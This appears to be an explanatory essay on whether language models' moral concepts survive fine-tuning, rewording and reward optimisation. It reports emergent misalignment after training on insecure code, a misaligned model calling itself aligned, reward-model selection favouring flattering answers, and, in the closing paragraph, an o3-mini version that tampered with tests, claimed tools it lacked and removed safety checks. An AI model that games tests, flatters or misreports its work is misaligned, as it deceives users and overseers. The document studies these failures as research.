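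The versions trained on medical, financial and sports advice labelled their most harmful answers as their own 88–99% of the time, but did so for their harmless answers no more often than chance. The version trained on insecure code instead labelled 97% of its harmless answers as its own and only 14% of its harmful ones. When asked whether it was more like an aligned or a misaligned AI system, it chose the aligned one every time, although for 65% of the test questions at least one of its ten answers was harmful.

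A model must distinguish its harmful answers from harmless ones to consistently claim or consistently disown them. Both groups therefore seem to have retained the distinction, and their main failure is in applying it. The models were much worse at grading harm on a scale. They underrated the harm in their harmful answers and overrated it in their harmless ones, although any imprecise rater would do the same.

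The misaligned behaviour is also easy to reverse, which suggests that the models keep their moral distinctions. Wang and colleagues trained a misaligned GPT-4o on fewer than 150 examples of secure code, and misaligned answers fell to 0.1%. Training on correct health advice, which has nothing to do with code, reduced them to 0.5%. So few examples probably could not teach a model about crime, medicine and cruelty from scratch.

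But the speed of recovery may be partly an artefact of the data. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that almost immediate recovery depended largely on a difference in length between the harmful and harmless answers. Once the lengths matched, models could switch repeatedly between good and bad behaviour. This fits the idea that training changes how models use their moral concepts more than whether they have them, but developers still need the good behaviour to last.

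### The same dilemma in other words

Rewording a question shouldn't change the answer if the facts stay the same. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, compared models with people on moral dilemmas and found that the models had a stronger bias towards inaction. Most models were also biased towards answering "no", so their advice could reverse when the question was worded the opposite way. The researchers then compared models with and without fine-tuning and concluded that both biases probably come from the training that turns a model into a chatbot.

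The preference for inaction is called omission bias. *CogBias* (2026) defines it as judging a harmful omission less harshly than an equally harmful act, and distinguishes it from status quo bias, a preference for leaving things as they are. Someone with omission bias might blame a doctor more for giving a vaccine that killed a patient than for withholding one that would have saved the patient's life.

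We can't distinguish omission bias from a habit of saying "no" with a single question. For example, we could ask two models whether a doctor should give a risky vaccine and, separately, whether the doctor should withhold it.

| Question | "Yes" from a model that opposes vaccination | "Yes" from a model that tends to say "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Should the doctor give the vaccine? | 30% | 30% |
| Should the doctor withhold it? | 70% | 30% |

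If we ask only the first question, both models support vaccination 30% of the time, so they look equally opposed to it. The second question shows that one model has a consistent view, while the other now supports vaccination 70% of the time and so has no preference on average. Similarly, swapping the order of two options in a multiple-choice question can detect a tendency to choose whichever comes first.

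Omission bias may reflect a moral view, unlike a habit of saying "no". Many people and some philosophers believe that causing a death is worse than allowing one. *OMIT the Action* (2026) therefore aims to measure omission bias that stays the same under different framings, in cases where philosophers disagree. A model that still prefers inaction when the question is reworded might match one human concept of wrongdoing and conflict with another.

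If chatbot training causes these biases, they don't show that the moral concepts a model learned from text are unstable. The model may represent the dilemma well and then answer cautiously because its trainers rewarded caution. Researchers could check this by comparing how the base model and the chatbot represent the reworded dilemmas internally.

A model's moral preferences can also change with the language of the prompt. *Decoding Multilingual Moral Preferences* (2024) found this when it gave models dilemmas, in several languages, about whom a self-driving car should save. Some variation would be reasonable, because a user who writes in another language may expect local standards. But the models' preferences also differed from people's, sometimes very strongly, so accurate adaptation to local views can't explain all of the variation.

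Changing a prompt without changing its meaning can also alter how malicious a model's answers are, at least after harmful fine-tuning. Li and colleagues found this when they paraphrased prompts or added random tokens to the end. They could partly predict the effect from where the altered prompt lay relative to the training data in the original model's internal representations. Random tokens add nothing to a question's moral content, so a better or worse understanding of harm did not cause these changes.

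### Moral questions and factual ones

Dilemmas may look unusually fragile because they are close calls. Suppose a change of wording cuts the odds of a "yes" to a third, whatever the question. If a model said "yes" to a dilemma 50% of the time, its odds fall from 1:1 to 1:3, so it now says "yes" 25% of the time. If it said "yes" 98% of the time when asked whether ice melts in a warm room, its odds fall from 49:1 to about 16:1, and it still says "yes" 94% of the time. The rewording changes the odds by the same factor in both cases, but only the answer to the dilemma seems to have reversed.

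A fair comparison would therefore match moral and physical questions by how sure the model is to begin with. For example, researchers could pair "Is it wrong to hurt a child for fun?" with the melting ice, and a disputed question about fairness with a difficult one about which of two objects will fall over. They could then reword, reorder and translate all four. If the moral answer changed more in each pair, that would be good evidence that moral concepts are less stable than physical ones.

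Costa and Vicente made a related comparison after harmful fine-tuning. They had models answer a questionnaire based on Moral Foundations Theory in the roles of 100 different people, rating each question from 0 to 5 and repeating it ten times. The original GPT-4o gave the lowest or highest rating 19% of the time, compared with 73% after training on insecure code and 48% after training on secure code. In 109 of 3,000 cases, the model trained on insecure code gave ratings at least four points apart to the same question in the same role. This happened twice after training on secure code and never in the original model.

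Factual knowledge held up much better. After training on insecure code, none of the four model families became detectably less accurate on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. GPT-4o also answered all 300 questions correctly when it had to look up numbers in a table, so it could still follow the instructions.

However, the factual questions didn't ask the model to play a role. After GPT-4o was trained on insecure code, the share of extreme answers it gave to a personality questionnaire in the same 100 roles also rose, from 30% to 60%, even though personality isn't a moral subject. The instability seems to affect judgements about what a person is like or would say, whether or not those judgements are about morality, so it is weak evidence that moral concepts are more fragile than physical ones.

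### Selecting for approval

Developers often train a reward model, a network that learns from people's ratings to predict how much they will approve of an answer. They then train a language model to score highly on it, or have the language model write many answers and keep the highest-scoring one. Both methods select for predicted approval, which is a stand-in for quality. Over-optimisation occurs when the score keeps rising while quality falls.

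*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) illustrates this with a model that can give only three answers. It gives each of two ordinary answers 49% of the time and a rare bad one 2% of the time. The learned score is 0.6 × quality + 0.4 × a feature that has nothing to do with quality. Suppose that this feature is flattery and that the answers have the following values:

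| Answer | How often the model gives it | True quality | Flattery | Learned score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 49% | 0.9 | 0 | 0.54 |
| Mediocre | 49% | 0.6 | 0 | 0.36 |
| Flattering | 2% | 0.3 | 1 | 0.58 |

Across the model's usual output, the learned score has a correlation of 0.82 with true quality, and it correctly ranks the good answer above the mediocre one. The only answer it scores wrongly appears once in 50 attempts.

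Suppose we generate n answers and keep the one with the highest learned score. We keep the flattering answer if it appears at least once, which has probability 1 − 0.98ⁿ. We keep the mediocre answer only if all n answers are mediocre, which has probability 0.49ⁿ. Otherwise, we keep the good answer.

| Answers generated | Chance of keeping the flattering answer | Average learned score | Average true quality |
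|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 8% | 0.53 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 18% | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| 50 | 64% | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| 100 | 87% | 0.57 | 0.38 |

A little selection improves true quality because it mostly replaces mediocre answers with good ones. With more selection, there are no mediocre answers left to remove, and the flattering answer becomes increasingly likely to be chosen. With 100 attempts, true quality is about half of what it was with no selection. A developer who looked only at the learned score would miss this decline, because that score rises steadily and is highest at 100 attempts.

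Only some errors in a score have this effect. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that adding the same constant to every answer's score would make all the scores wrong but leave the ranking unchanged, so selection would do no harm. The damage comes from errors that favour particular answers, especially errors that selection can find. True quality can also rise steadily, fall from the start, or fall and then recover, depending on these errors.

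### Measurements of over-optimisation

Observing over-optimisation directly would require people to rate the quality of a very large number of answers. In 2023, Gao and colleagues avoided this by using a fixed "gold" reward model in place of people. They optimised language models against other reward models that only approximated the gold one. According to the summary in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), the gold score first rose roughly with the square root of the language model's distance from its starting point, and then declined. This distance is the KL divergence, which measures how much the probabilities of different answers have changed.

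The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports a similar decline when developers train a language model directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. Where there is a reward model, retraining it on new human ratings slows the decline, but each round helps less than the one before.

A more recent example uses rubrics, lists of criteria that an answer should meet. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a model trained on medical questions at first improved on both its training score and a separate, harder medical test. After about 240 steps, its score on the harder test peaked at 31.2% and began to fall, while its training score kept rising to 72%. The gap between the two widened from 29 to 44 points. In a similar experiment on science questions, the separate score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

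Neither score in the rubric experiment came from a model of human approval, so the experiment shows that over-optimisation is a more general problem, not that approval is an especially bad target. Reward models trained on people's preferences also have faults of their own, such as learning to favour longer answers because people tend to prefer them (*Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, 2025). Training several reward models and distrusting answers they disagree on can help, but not if they all favour length.

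Selection can also reward a system for using the vocabulary of good judgement when its judgement hasn't improved. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* cites an experiment in which a change to a prompt raised the measured quality of a system's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The system had copied the right words but was no more precise at identifying defects. A score for moral reasoning could have the same weakness, since it is easier to write "this could hurt vulnerable people" under every answer than to work out which plans would hurt them.

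### What fails under optimisation

In the example of the flattering answer, the reward model has the faulty concept. It learned a concept that matches quality on most answers but not on a rare kind. Leong objects that training may favour what raters approve of over what is good for people, which is a common cause of this error. Better ratings or more examples of flattery could correct the concept.

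The language model that writes the flattering answer may not have this fault, because training rewards it for flattery whether or not it can recognise flattery as bad for the user. If so, correcting its concept of a good answer would change nothing while the reward stayed the same. To find out which model is at fault, researchers could have the language model rate its own answers before and after optimisation. If it still ranks the honest answer above the flattering one, it has kept the concept but stopped acting on it.

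A model rewarded for exploiting a flaw can also start to behave badly in other ways. Wang and colleagues studied a version of OpenAI's o3-mini that had learned to cheat on programming tasks by tampering with the tests, which it did about 80% of the time. It showed no misalignment on their main test. But compared with a version that a stricter grader had kept from cheating, it more often claimed to have used tools it didn't have, and more often removed safety checks that stood in the way of its task.
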